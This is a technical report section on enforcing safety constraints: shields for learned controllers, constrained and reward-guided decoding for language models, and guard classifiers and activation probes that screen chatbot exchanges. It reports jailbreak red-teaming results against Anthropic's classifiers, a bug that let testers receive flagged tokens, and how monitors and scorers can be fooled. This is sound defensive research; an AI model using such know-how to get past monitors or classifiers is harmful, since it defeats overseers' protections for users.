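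Once a check has identified the safe actions, there are three ways to enforce them. Suppose the car is 45 m from the edge and can now brake by any amount up to 5 m/s², but its network outputs only 1 m/s². *Replacement* discards that output and uses a safe action, such as full braking. *Projection* uses the safe action nearest to the output, which here is about 3.6 m/s². *Masking* limits the network to the range from about 3.6 to 5 m/s² before it selects an action.

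Projection changes the command least but leaves the car in a worse position than full braking does. After a second of braking at 3.6 m/s², the car is 26.8 m from the edge and needs all of that distance to stop, so it must brake fully from then on. After a second of full braking, it is 27.5 m from the edge and needs only 22.5 m to stop.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane, training each of five learning algorithms ten times. None of the three methods allowed a safety violation, while the unprotected controllers continued to have some even after their performance levelled off. On the quadcopter, the harder task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection. Penalizing each unsafe proposal improved the results further, and the protected controllers then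 outperformed the average unprotected one.

Projection had the same problem in these experiments as in the car example. Projected actions lie on the boundary of the safe set, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave very little room for the next action. Small numerical errors sometimes left no solution, and the software had to fall back on an earlier plan or a backup controller. Masking worked well when the controller chose from a short list of actions. For continuous actions, masking required the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range, and its results on the quadcopter were mixed.

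This ranking may not hold for a frozen network, because the researchers compared the methods during training. The replacement method they tested picked a safe action at random, which helps a learner explore but is of no use to a finished controller. Their continuous version of masking rescales every action to fit the safe range, so it would change a frozen network's safe commands as well as its unsafe ones. Masking is simple when a frozen network chooses from a short list of actions. The software sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the other probabilities so they add up to 1.

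### Shields on trained controllers

Shi and colleagues' programmatic shields, such as the quadcopter program near the start of this report, override a trained network when its command differs from a simple linear controller's by more than a threshold. To make a shield, their software slightly varies the state and command to estimate how the system responds. It then looks for starting states from which the linear controller would fail and adjusts that controller until none remain. Finally, it runs the system repeatedly to find a threshold that gives few violations and few unnecessary overrides.

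The shields were tested on eight simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. They were compared with VRL, an earlier method whose shields predict the next state and check it with a more complicated polynomial formula.

| System | Unsafe runs with no shield | Overrides per 1,000 runs, VRL | Overrides per 1,000 runs, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 18.2% | 296 | 232 |
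| Pendulum, 1 m | 4.1% | 50 | 45 |
| Cart and pole, smaller network | 4.7% | 1,941 | 1,133 |
| Self-driving car, narrower lane | 6.0% | 292 | 139 |
| Four-car platoon | 0.7% | 18 | 17 |
| Average of all eight | 7.9% | 473 | 313 |

No run was unsafe with either kind of shield. Overrides averaged 313 in 5 million steps, or about one command in 16,000, so the networks kept almost complete control. The new shields added an average of 1.28 seconds of running time, compared with 2.76 for VRL, and used 0.85 MB of memory. Making one took about two minutes.

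The shields also made the systems slower to settle. Shi and colleagues measured this as the number of steps needed to reach a steady state, not as lost reward. The networks took 13.3 steps alone and 23.6 with a shield, nearly as many as the 25.1 the shield's controller took alone. Fewer than one override per three runs seems too few to slow the average run this much, so the override and step counts may come from different conditions.

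The absence of violations was measured, not proved. The software verifies the linear controller, but it chooses the threshold by trial, and a command close to a safe one may be unsafe. The verification also needs to cover only the states in which a run can begin. The pendulum starts within 20° of vertical and must stay within 30°, so the proof may not apply if the network has let it lean to 28° before the linear controller takes over.

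A shield with a badly tuned threshold can be worse than no shield, perhaps because switching between two controllers disturbs the system. With random thresholds, an average of 117 runs in 1,000 were unsafe, compared with 79 without a shield.

#### Checking every action

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) show that networks can do well in tests and still be unsafe. They trained more than 250 networks to steer a simulated particle around obstacles and selected the five best, none of which collided in 100 random trials. They then found unsafe behaviour in all five using a verifier, a program that searches all possible inputs for one that makes the network break a rule.

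In one study, a shield checked every action the networks chose against rules in temporal logic. In longer tests, the networks had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62% without the shield and no collisions with it. The shield overrode between 5.3% and 11.0% of actions, so most overrides probably did not prevent a collision. It also made the system 31 to 40 times slower.

To reduce this slowdown, Corsi, Amir and colleagues divided the possible inputs into regions and used the verifier to identify those where the network always behaves safely. The shield could stay off in these regions without weakening the guarantee. It then ran for 29% to 45% of decisions, and the system was 13 to 22 times slower than with no shield. In a second task, where a robot navigates without a map, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. They skipped the formal verification in that task, so the guarantee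 there is only probabilistic.

The verification took about two hours per network on a computing cluster, and engineers would have to repeat it after every retraining. Unlike an ordinary shield, it also requires access to the network's parameters. The method therefore lacks some of the independence from the base model that makes shields attractive.

### Rules and models that change

The shields described so far require engineers to know every obstacle in advance. A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, and computing a new shield each time may take too long. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues compute one small shield for each possible obstacle beforehand and combine the relevant ones while the robot is moving.

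The combined shield first allows only the actions that all the relevant shields allow. This can still lead the robot to a state with no permitted action, for example if one shield permits only a left turn there and another permits only a right turn. The software therefore repeats the discarding procedure described above until every remaining state has a permitted action. It also treats everything beyond the robot's sensor range as unsafe, and keeps using the old shield until it finds a new one that covers the robot's current position.

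In simulation, the robot never broke a safety rule. Preparation took a few minutes, and each update took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. That may be fast enough for a slow robot, but a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover 40 m during a two-second update.

Two papers replace the strict guarantee with a limit on risk. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of every action in every state and blocks actions whose risk is above a chosen threshold. In a simulated room where an agent can slip into lava, the agent kept its distance from the lava at thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, but a few violations still occurred during training. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield for cases where engineers lack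 a full model of the environment. The method starts from a set of states they already trust, uses one batch of data to propose a larger set, and tests that set on a separate batch. The shield adopts the larger set only if it passes the test.

### Where the guarantee can fail

A safety proof for a shield holds for every future step only if the specification, the abstraction, the sensing and the backup action are all correct.

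#### The specification

The rule "never cross the edge" allows a car to brake fully with a lorry close behind. Engineers can add a rule about the lorry, but the two rules may conflict. According to Krasowski and colleagues, designers often settle for a weaker standard that does not count unavoidable accidents caused by others. A specification can also be too strict, and a car that stays parked at the roadside satisfies most safety rules.

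A method may be unable to enforce some reasonable rules. For example, the shields of Shi and colleagues require a safe region without holes or dents, so they cannot enforce a rule that allows passing an obstacle on either side. All these rules refer to measurable quantities such as distance and speed. It is a separate question whether rules about language can be specified in a comparable way.

#### The abstraction

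Suppose rain reduces the car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², so that it needs 50 m to stop. A shield computed for a dry road would let it continue at 65 m from the edge. A second later it would be 45 m away and unable to stop in time. A shield computed for a wet road would prevent this, but it would make the car brake whenever it is closer than 70 m, even on dry days, when 60 m is enough.

Another weakness of the method of Alshiekh and colleagues is that the shield stops restricting the controller once the environment does something that the abstraction excludes. The shield only has to work in environments that match the model, so the game counts as won from that point. A separate monitor that compares predictions with events could detect the mismatch and trigger an emergency response. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer that includes such a monitor.

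Models that are accurate enough can also be too large to use. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a precise technique for finding the winning region, becomes impractical for systems with more than about four state variables, and a single drone has six for its position and velocity alone.

#### The sensing

If the car's distance sensor can be wrong by up to 6 m, the true distance may be 59 m when the sensor reads 65 m, and continuing would leave the car 39 m from the edge. The shield has to assume the largest possible error and brake at any reading below 66 m. This works only if the error has a known limit, and a camera system that uses a neural network to recognise obstacles may not have one.

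Experiments can hide this problem. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The network received only the screen image, but the shield received the oxygen level and depth directly from the game software. The shield prevented every violation without reducing the score, but it could have made mistakes if it had to estimate those values from the screen.

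Limited visibility also restricts speed. If fog limits the car's sensors to 30 m and the shield treats everything beyond that as a possible cliff, the car can travel at no more than about 13 m/s.

#### The backup action

The shield's guarantee depends on the brakes responding on time. If they respond half a second late, the car travels another 10 m, and the decision to continue at 65 m leads to a crash. The shield's own running time adds to the delay, so a slow check can also break the guarantee. Sha requires engineers to verify that the simple controller runs on time, that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt it, and that the controller keeps working through every fault the design is meant to withstand.

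The system must also start inside the winning region. If someone switches on the shield when the car is already 30 m from the edge, no permitted action exists, and the car will go over even with full braking, though at a lower speed.

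## Restricting which words a language model can produce

Constrained decoding limits which tokens a language model can choose, just as a shield can limit a controller to a list of safe actions before it chooses one. Engineers mostly use it to make a model write output that other software can read, such as JSON. Some researchers also control token choice to make answers safer, either by removing dangerous continuations or by making them less likely.

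### Masking tokens

Suppose a program needs the model's answer as either {"safe": true} or {"safe": false}. Engineers can write this rule as an automaton, which is a set of states joined by arrows, each arrow standing for a character that may come next. Formats with brackets inside brackets need a grammar, along with a parser that keeps track of which brackets are still open. Before the model picks each token, the software does the following:

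1. It works out the current state from the text so far.
2. It marks every token that could still lead to a complete, valid output.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, and Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens, the new probability is

q(v) = p(v)/Z if v is permitted, and 0 otherwise.

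After the text `{"safe":`, the model might give "true" a probability of 0.3, "false" 0.1, and other tokens, such as "probably", a combined 0.6. If only "true" and "false" are allowed, Z is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the probability of "true" rises to 0.75 and that of "false" to 0.25.

Masking is a hard constraint because every finished output fits the grammar, whatever the model's parameters are. However, a model can reach its length limit before it closes the last bracket, and software may be unable to enforce a very complicated format. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each of which supports only part of the language for describing JSON formats. With a 369-field format for company filings, none of the outputs were valid.

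### Masking compared with conditioning

A mask checks whether each token can lead to a valid ending, but not how likely the model is to write one. Suppose a model starts with A with probability 0.9 and with B with probability 0.1. It then writes a valid ending with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Both starts can lead to a valid text, so the mask permits both, and A keeps its probability of 0.9.

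Now suppose the model writes 100 texts with no mask. About 90 start with A, and 9 of those are valid. The other 10 start with B, and 9 of those are valid. Half of the valid texts start with A, so the probability of A given that the whole text is valid is 50%.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the general formula. Let h(s) be the probability that the unconstrained model would turn the partial text s into a valid one. The correct probability of the next token v is

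p(v | s) × h(sv)/h(s).

For A this is 0.9 × 0.1/0.18 = 0.5. A mask in effect replaces any h(sv) above zero with 1.

The distortion can make a model's output violate its instructions. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked the language model Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then used masking to enforce a grammar that permits only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. Only 30% of the resulting strings ended in 1, because the model often started with 0, after which the mask allowed only 00000.

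### Grammar-aligned decoding

One way to sample from the correct distribution is to generate whole texts without a mask and discard the invalid ones. In the A and B example this takes between five and six attempts on average, but with a strict grammar it could take millions. Computing h exactly is also impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

Park and colleagues call the task of sampling from the correct distribution "grammar-aligned decoding". Their method, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and an estimate of h = 1 for every permitted start, then updates its estimates after each text it generates. If the first text starts with A, the mask removes 90% of the probability after A, so ASAp lowers its estimate of h for A to 0.1. The weights are now 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for A and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for B, which gives A a probability of 47%. Once a text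 has started with B, the estimate for B falls to 0.9 and A's probability rises to the correct 50%.

Real grammars permit far too many partial texts for ASAp to learn about them so quickly. Park and colleagues generated 2,000 samples for each of 36 programming and sentence-parsing problems with Mistral 7B. On one problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times, compared with 12 times for masking. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it was correct 69 times, compared with 363 for masking. *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) describes two alternatives that also converge to the correct distribution. One repeatedly edits a complete text, and the other develops many partial texts in parallel.

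A more recent method, SHIM, learns the correction in advance. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, trained a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar to estimate h from the parser's state and the candidate token. On average, SHIM's output distribution was four to five times closer to the correct one than masking's, and about ten times closer than ASAp's. ASAp was therefore further from the correct distribution than masking on average, probably because it had too few samples to converge. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

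All these corrections restore the relative probabilities that the model originally gave to the valid texts. This makes the output more natural, but safer only if the model already gave safe texts higher probabilities than unsafe ones.

### Reweighting tokens by a score

Reward-guided decoding is a soft alternative to masking. A separate scorer gives each candidate y a score r(y), and the software changes the probabilities to

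p′(y) ∝ p(y) exp(βr(y)),

where β sets the strength and the symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. This is the same as adding βr to a token's logit. OpenAI's token bias, described near the start of this report, is a special case in which a token's score never changes. Unlike activation steering, the method does not need access to the network's internal state.

Suppose an unsafe token has probability 0.8 and score 0, and a safe token has probability 0.2 and score 1. With β = 3, the safe token's weight is 0.2 × e³ ≈ 4.0, so its probability rises to 83%. With β = 5 it reaches 97%, but the unsafe token's probability never reaches zero for any finite β.

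A finished answer is easier to score than a single token, because the harm may depend on words the model has not yet written. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) therefore uses a prefix scorer, a network that predicts from a partial text how the finished one will score. The software can use these predictions to reweight every token, or it can generate several short blocks of text, keep the one with the best score, and continue from there. Developers usually want answers to be helpful as well as safe, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances the two with a calibration method instead of hand-tuning.

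#### When the scorer is wrong

The exponential formula can magnify a scorer's errors. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) shows that if scores are off by at most η, up to tanh(βη/2) of the probability can move to the wrong tokens. With β = 10 and errors of at most 0.1, this limit is 46%.

In one proposed method, a classifier estimates, for each candidate token, the probability that the finished answer will be safe. The software then removes every token whose estimate is below a threshold c. Classifier errors matter only when they move a token's estimate across the threshold. If every candidate falls below c, no tokens are left to choose from.

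With perfect estimates, Einbinder and colleagues can also limit how often the filter interferes with answers that would have been safe anyway. For a prompt that the model answers safely with probability p, the share of safe answers affected is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

If p is 0.95, the limit is about 5% for c = 0.5 and 21% for c = 0.8. The proof may not hold with a learned classifier, so the paper also describes how to set c using a separate collection of safe answers.

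Searching through more answers can make a scorer's mistakes more damaging, as Cobbe and colleagues found with their verifier. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses systems that generate N answers, discard those a safety model rejects, and return the one that a reward model rates highest. Suppose 1% of generated answers are unsafe, pass the safety check, and get a higher reward score than any safe answer can. The system then returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with N = 100 and 99% with N = 500. Wachi and colleagues prove that keeping the final choice close to the model's original probabilities limits this effect, but the system can still return unsafe answers that passed the check.

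### Safety budgets

A text can become harmful gradually, through many tokens that each look acceptable. Some methods therefore keep a running total. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), a cost model gives each new token a safety cost of zero or more, and the total for an answer must not exceed a budget d. In the simplest case, the remaining budget z changes by

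z ← z − cost,

starting from z = d. (The full version also discounts later costs.) With a budget of 10, an answer that has already cost 7 can continue with text that costs 2 but not with text that costs 5.

Limiting the cost of every answer is stricter than limiting the average cost. If half of a model's answers have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 20, the average stays within a budget of 10, but half of the answers exceed it. Ji and colleagues enforce the limit on every answer by treating any answer that exhausts its budget as infinitely bad.

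They prove that the resulting system is safe "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. The probability refers to the random choice of tokens, and "safe" means only that the total cost stays within the budget. The guarantee therefore depends on the chosen budget and on the cost model, which is itself a trained network. If the cost model gives dangerous advice a low cost, that advice can count as safe. The theorem also assumes that the system follows the best possible policy for choosing tokens and that this policy has a finite cost. The cost is finite only if some way of answering always stays within the budget.

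The working system, InferenceGuard, only approximates this policy. It generates a limited number of continuations, uses a small trained network to predict which will stay within the budget, and keeps the best. On a standard set of safety prompts, the cost model scored 91.04% of answers as within the budget with Alpaca 7B, a model without safety training, and 100% with the safety-trained Beaver 7B. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks for future work.

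A penalty that accumulates over an answer can also favour short answers. When Ji and colleagues added a safety penalty to ARGS, an earlier reward-guided method, its answers were safe but scored very low on helpfulness, mostly because they were very short.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) reduces the risk of copying copyrighted text by limiting how far the output probabilities may move from those of a second model that developers consider safe. Each token uses up some of a total budget K, and tokens that use little leave more for later. This ensures that no text is more than e^K times as likely as it would be under the safe model. If the safe model would reproduce a passage once in a billion attempts and K is 5, the combined system does so at most about 150 times in a billion. This guarantee does not need a cost model, but it is weak if the safe model is itself likely to reproduce copyrighted text.

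### Do required formats weaken reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) compared using a mode that enforces JSON, asking for a format in the prompt, and letting the model answer freely before a model converts the answer to the format. Strict formats tended to reduce performance on reasoning tasks, while converting a free answer gave nearly the same results as leaving it in ordinary language. Strict formats sometimes improved classification. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode on a medical diagnosis dataset, perhaps because the mode ruled out answers that were not among the allowed options.

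*CRANE* (2025) attributes the losses to grammars that permit only the final answer, which stop models from writing out the intermediate steps they use to solve hard problems. CRANE adds rules to the grammar that let the model reason before it answers. This improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on tests of mathematics and logic, compared with both ordinary masking and no constraint.

#### The dispute over masking

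Critics replied that masking itself was not the cause. dottxt, a company that makes constrained decoding software, argued in 2024 that the original comparisons were unfair. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open-weight models using the same prompt with and without a mask. The models were at least as accurate with the mask as without it.

Much of the improvement came from the scoring method. When Gemma 2 9B had to reason inside a JSON object, it scored 0% on GSM8K without a mask and 86.7% with one. The unmasked answers almost never matched the exact format, and a correct answer in the wrong format counted as wrong. Some masks also contained a hint. In a task that required joining the last letters of four names, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% when the mask enforced only the format and 71.0% when it also required exactly four letters.

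Nguyen, Silva and colleagues also prove that a mask cannot make a correct answer less likely if the mask permits that answer. The distortion described earlier can still occur, because they compare masking with a single unconstrained attempt. Suppose that in the A and B example each start has only one valid ending, and that the text starting with B is correct. An unconstrained model writes that text 9% of the time, and a masked model writes it 10% of the time. Discarding invalid texts until a valid one appears would produce it 50% of the time. They also treat the model's reasoning as fixed, so the proof does not cover masks that apply while the model is still reasoning.

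#### Results on newer models

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, using JSON and three other formats. Where possible, they also recovered answers from badly formatted output. Across the six open-weight models, most of the drop in accuracy came from requesting the format. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it.

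The table shows results for some of the models, averaged over the three subjects. Changes are in percentage points from free text.

| Model | Accuracy in free text | Format requested | Format also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
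| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The three newest closed models scored no worse on average when the prompt asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano also did well with enforced JSON, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points with enforced XML, another data format. The model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues suggest that its training in structured output focused on JSON. All the closed models they tested are small or fast versions, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

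Enforcing an output format lowers some models' scores much more than others'. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) found that enforcing JSON lowered the score of Qwen3 8B by 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b by 4.4 and Llama 3.1 8B by 25.3. An earlier, very low score for Qwen was wrong because the test had cut off the model's reasoning. An operator would need to measure the effect on the exact model it plans to use.

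Letting the model reason freely before it formats its answer removes most of the accuracy loss. When Lee and colleagues had the open-weight models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons with the one-step method and worsened in 2. The second step roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues also tested a version that applies the mask only to the final answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens.

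### Form and meaning

An automaton can check whether a text is valid JSON, which depends only on the characters and their order, but not whether the contents are true. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none filled in more than 80.4% of the values correctly. Enforcing the format on three of the models, including GPT-5.4, changed the accuracy of the values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points.

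An automaton that reads characters can block a word however the model divides it into tokens, but the model can still express the same idea with a synonym, like the "saucepan" in OpenAI's example. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then used a mask to ban both words and permit only alternatives such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5 4B still classified 85.8% of the reviews correctly, compared with 94.6% without the ban. The researchers consider this promising for content filtering, because a model can still give a useful answer without the prohibited words. However, a model could just as easily express a harmful answer in other words.

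A list of banned words cannot reliably identify harmful advice. "Take two tablets every four hours" is good advice for one medicine and dangerous for another, and harmful instructions for mixing chemicals may contain only ordinary words. Blocking such advice requires judging what the text means in context. In practice, a trained scorer does this, either by guiding the choice of each token or, like the classifiers in the next section, by judging the finished text. A mask can then guarantee that the score stays above a threshold, but not that the advice is harmless.

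Designers can avoid this problem when the list of possible answers is short. If a medical assistant needs only twenty replies, doctors can check each one in advance, and a mask can guarantee that the model writes nothing else. The model may still give the wrong reply, such as advising rest when the patient needs an ambulance.

A mask can also remove a safe answer. Suppose a user asks for help with a crime and the required format allows only a choice from a numbered list of methods. A safety-trained model might give a refusal a probability of 99%, but the mask would set that probability to zero and scale up the remaining 1%, so the model would have to choose a method. To prevent this, the designer has to include refusal among the permitted outputs.

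## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A guard model scores a whole text for harm, so it can catch dangerous advice in ordinary words that a list of banned tokens would miss. It is usually a small language model, and an operator can use it to screen requests to the base model, the base model's answers, or both. When the score passes a threshold, the software refuses the request or cuts off the answer. A guard is a soft constraint because a harmful text can still score below the threshold.

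Anthropic has published detailed figures for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, which cover only help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because this subject is narrow, their low refusal rates are weak evidence of how often a classifier would refuse if it also had to judge insults, fraud and medical advice.

### From a written policy to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built the first generation as follows:

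1. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of restricted and permitted kinds of content. In chemistry, the list permits explaining school chemistry and restricts helping someone acquire or purify controlled chemicals.
2. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Software translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples, and a language model invented new attacks, so that the classifiers would not depend on one language or wording.
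4. The team added ordinary harmless conversations and fine-tuned one language model to classify requests and another to classify answers.

This constitution is closer to a list of topics, whereas the one Lowet and Kurzeja used for their adapters describes how a model should behave in general. The permitted topics matter as much as the restricted ones, because a classifier that has had no examples of harmless chemistry may learn to flag any mention of chemicals. When a new danger appears, engineers can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

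The classifier learns its boundary from the generated examples and does not use the list of rules when it runs, so a rule that produced few or unrealistic examples may have little effect.

### Stopping an answer midway

Chat services display an answer while the model is still generating it. A classifier that checked only the finished answer would either delay every answer or act after the user had read it. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier therefore estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, generation stops.

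Later text cannot undo a stop. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the scores for three successive tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The answer ends at the second token, although by the third it would have looked safe again. To match this, Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier on the highest score so far,

max(s₁, s₂, …, s_t),

which penalises a single spike in a harmless answer. They introduced the maximum gradually, because under it only the highest-scoring token influences training, and this can make training unstable.

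A classifier that stops an answer partway cannot take back what the user has already read. The software around the classifier can also fail. During tests of an early version, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, which at first looked like a successful attack on the classifier.

### Setting the threshold

Engineers usually set a threshold by running the guard on conversations they believe to be harmless. With 10,000 such conversations and an acceptable false-positive rate of 0.1%, they choose the threshold that only ten conversations exceed. They then measure how many harmful exchanges the guard catches at that setting. At a lower threshold, the guard catches more harmful exchanges but also refuses more harmless users.

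Each of the two classifiers has its own threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The classifiers could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, the set of harmless requests that sound harmful. They could also refuse at most 5% of the single questions in WildChat.

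An early prototype, tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for any company to offer it to customers. In more than 3,000 hours of attacks by paid testers, nobody obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. On a sample of the testers' prompts, 14% of attacks succeeded against safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

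The version meant for deployment used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the success rate of automated jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. It also mentions a bug bounty that turned up one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most harmful questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues had reported none, so this one probably came from a different round of testing.

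### Scoring the request and the answer together

The output classifier from 2025 scored answers without the requests that led to them, but an answer such as "The second one is stronger" may be harmless or dangerous, depending on the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which scores the request first and then the whole exchange as the model generates the answer. In the earlier notation, the constraint C now receives both x and f(x).

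The change required no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well when the researchers ran it on whole exchanges. To compare the two designs, they counted high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that obtain answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more computation, because a larger model had to process every answer.

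### A cheap check before an expensive one

A cascade saves computation by running a small classifier on every exchange and a larger one only on those the small one flags. The small classifier can use a low threshold for flagging because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

Let the second stage cost 1 unit per exchange. In the cascade of Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage costs about a third as much and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the average cost is

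1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units.

The first stage accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433 units, or 77%. Halving that amount would reduce the total to 0.27 units, while halving the share of traffic passed on would reduce it only to 0.38.

A cascade also misses whatever its first stage misses. If each stage caught 95% of the harmful exchanges it received, the two together would catch only about 90%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data.

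### Probes as the first stage

The cheapest first stage is a probe, because it reuses activations that the base model has to compute anyway. At each token t it calculates

z_t = w · a_t + b,

where a_t is a list of the activations from every layer, and training sets w and b. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for a model with 27 billion parameters this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

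Scores for single tokens are noisy, so the software keeps a running average s and updates it at each token:

s ← (1 − γ)s + γz_t.

Suppose γ = 0.1, s starts at −2 and the threshold is 0. A single token with a score of 8 raises s only to −1, so the answer continues. Four consecutive tokens that each score 4 raise s to −1.4, −0.86, −0.37 and then 0.06, which triggers a flag.

Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. If a harmful answer opens with a harmless paragraph, ordinary training pushes the probe to flag that paragraph too. Cunningham and colleagues weight the error at each token in proportion to exp(z_t), where z_t is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. Rating the harmless opening as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the training error, while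 a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did better than the cascade's small classifier and nearly as well as the large one. It also flagged more harmless science questions. Its scores agreed less closely with the large classifier's than the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and averaging probe and large classifier worked better than using either alone. (Whether a guard fails on the same requests as the model it protects is a separate matter.)

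Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output. The recorded attacks are weak evidence for this, since the people who wrote them were probably not trying to defeat a probe that reads activations. Live testing of the finished system is better evidence.

In that system, the probe screens every exchange and passes 5.5% of them to the classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe uses almost no compute, so the system averages about 0.055 units of compute per exchange, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so each new base model needs a new probe.

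OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar order of checks for the company's internal monitoring. Activation probes come first, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. Anthropic also runs monitors that work by translating activations into text, but according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

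### Baselines behind the reported improvements

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. In the table, computation is relative to separate input and output classifiers.

| Design | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
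| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The headline 40-fold saving in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four designs. Relative to separate classifiers, the saving is about 29-fold. The two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer second-stage model and better software account for a factor of 3, which leaves about 1.8 for the cascade. The calculation above gives 2.3 instead, possibly because the published proportions are rounded and the exchanges passed on may be longer than average. A reported hundredfold saving comes from the recorded attacks and is relative to running the large classifier on everything. On real traffic, where the probe passed on 5.5%, the same comparison gives a factor of about 18.

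According to Anthropic, the final system uses roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0. The corresponding figure from 2025, 23.7%, was for a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same classifier uses a smaller percentage when the model it guards needs more computation.

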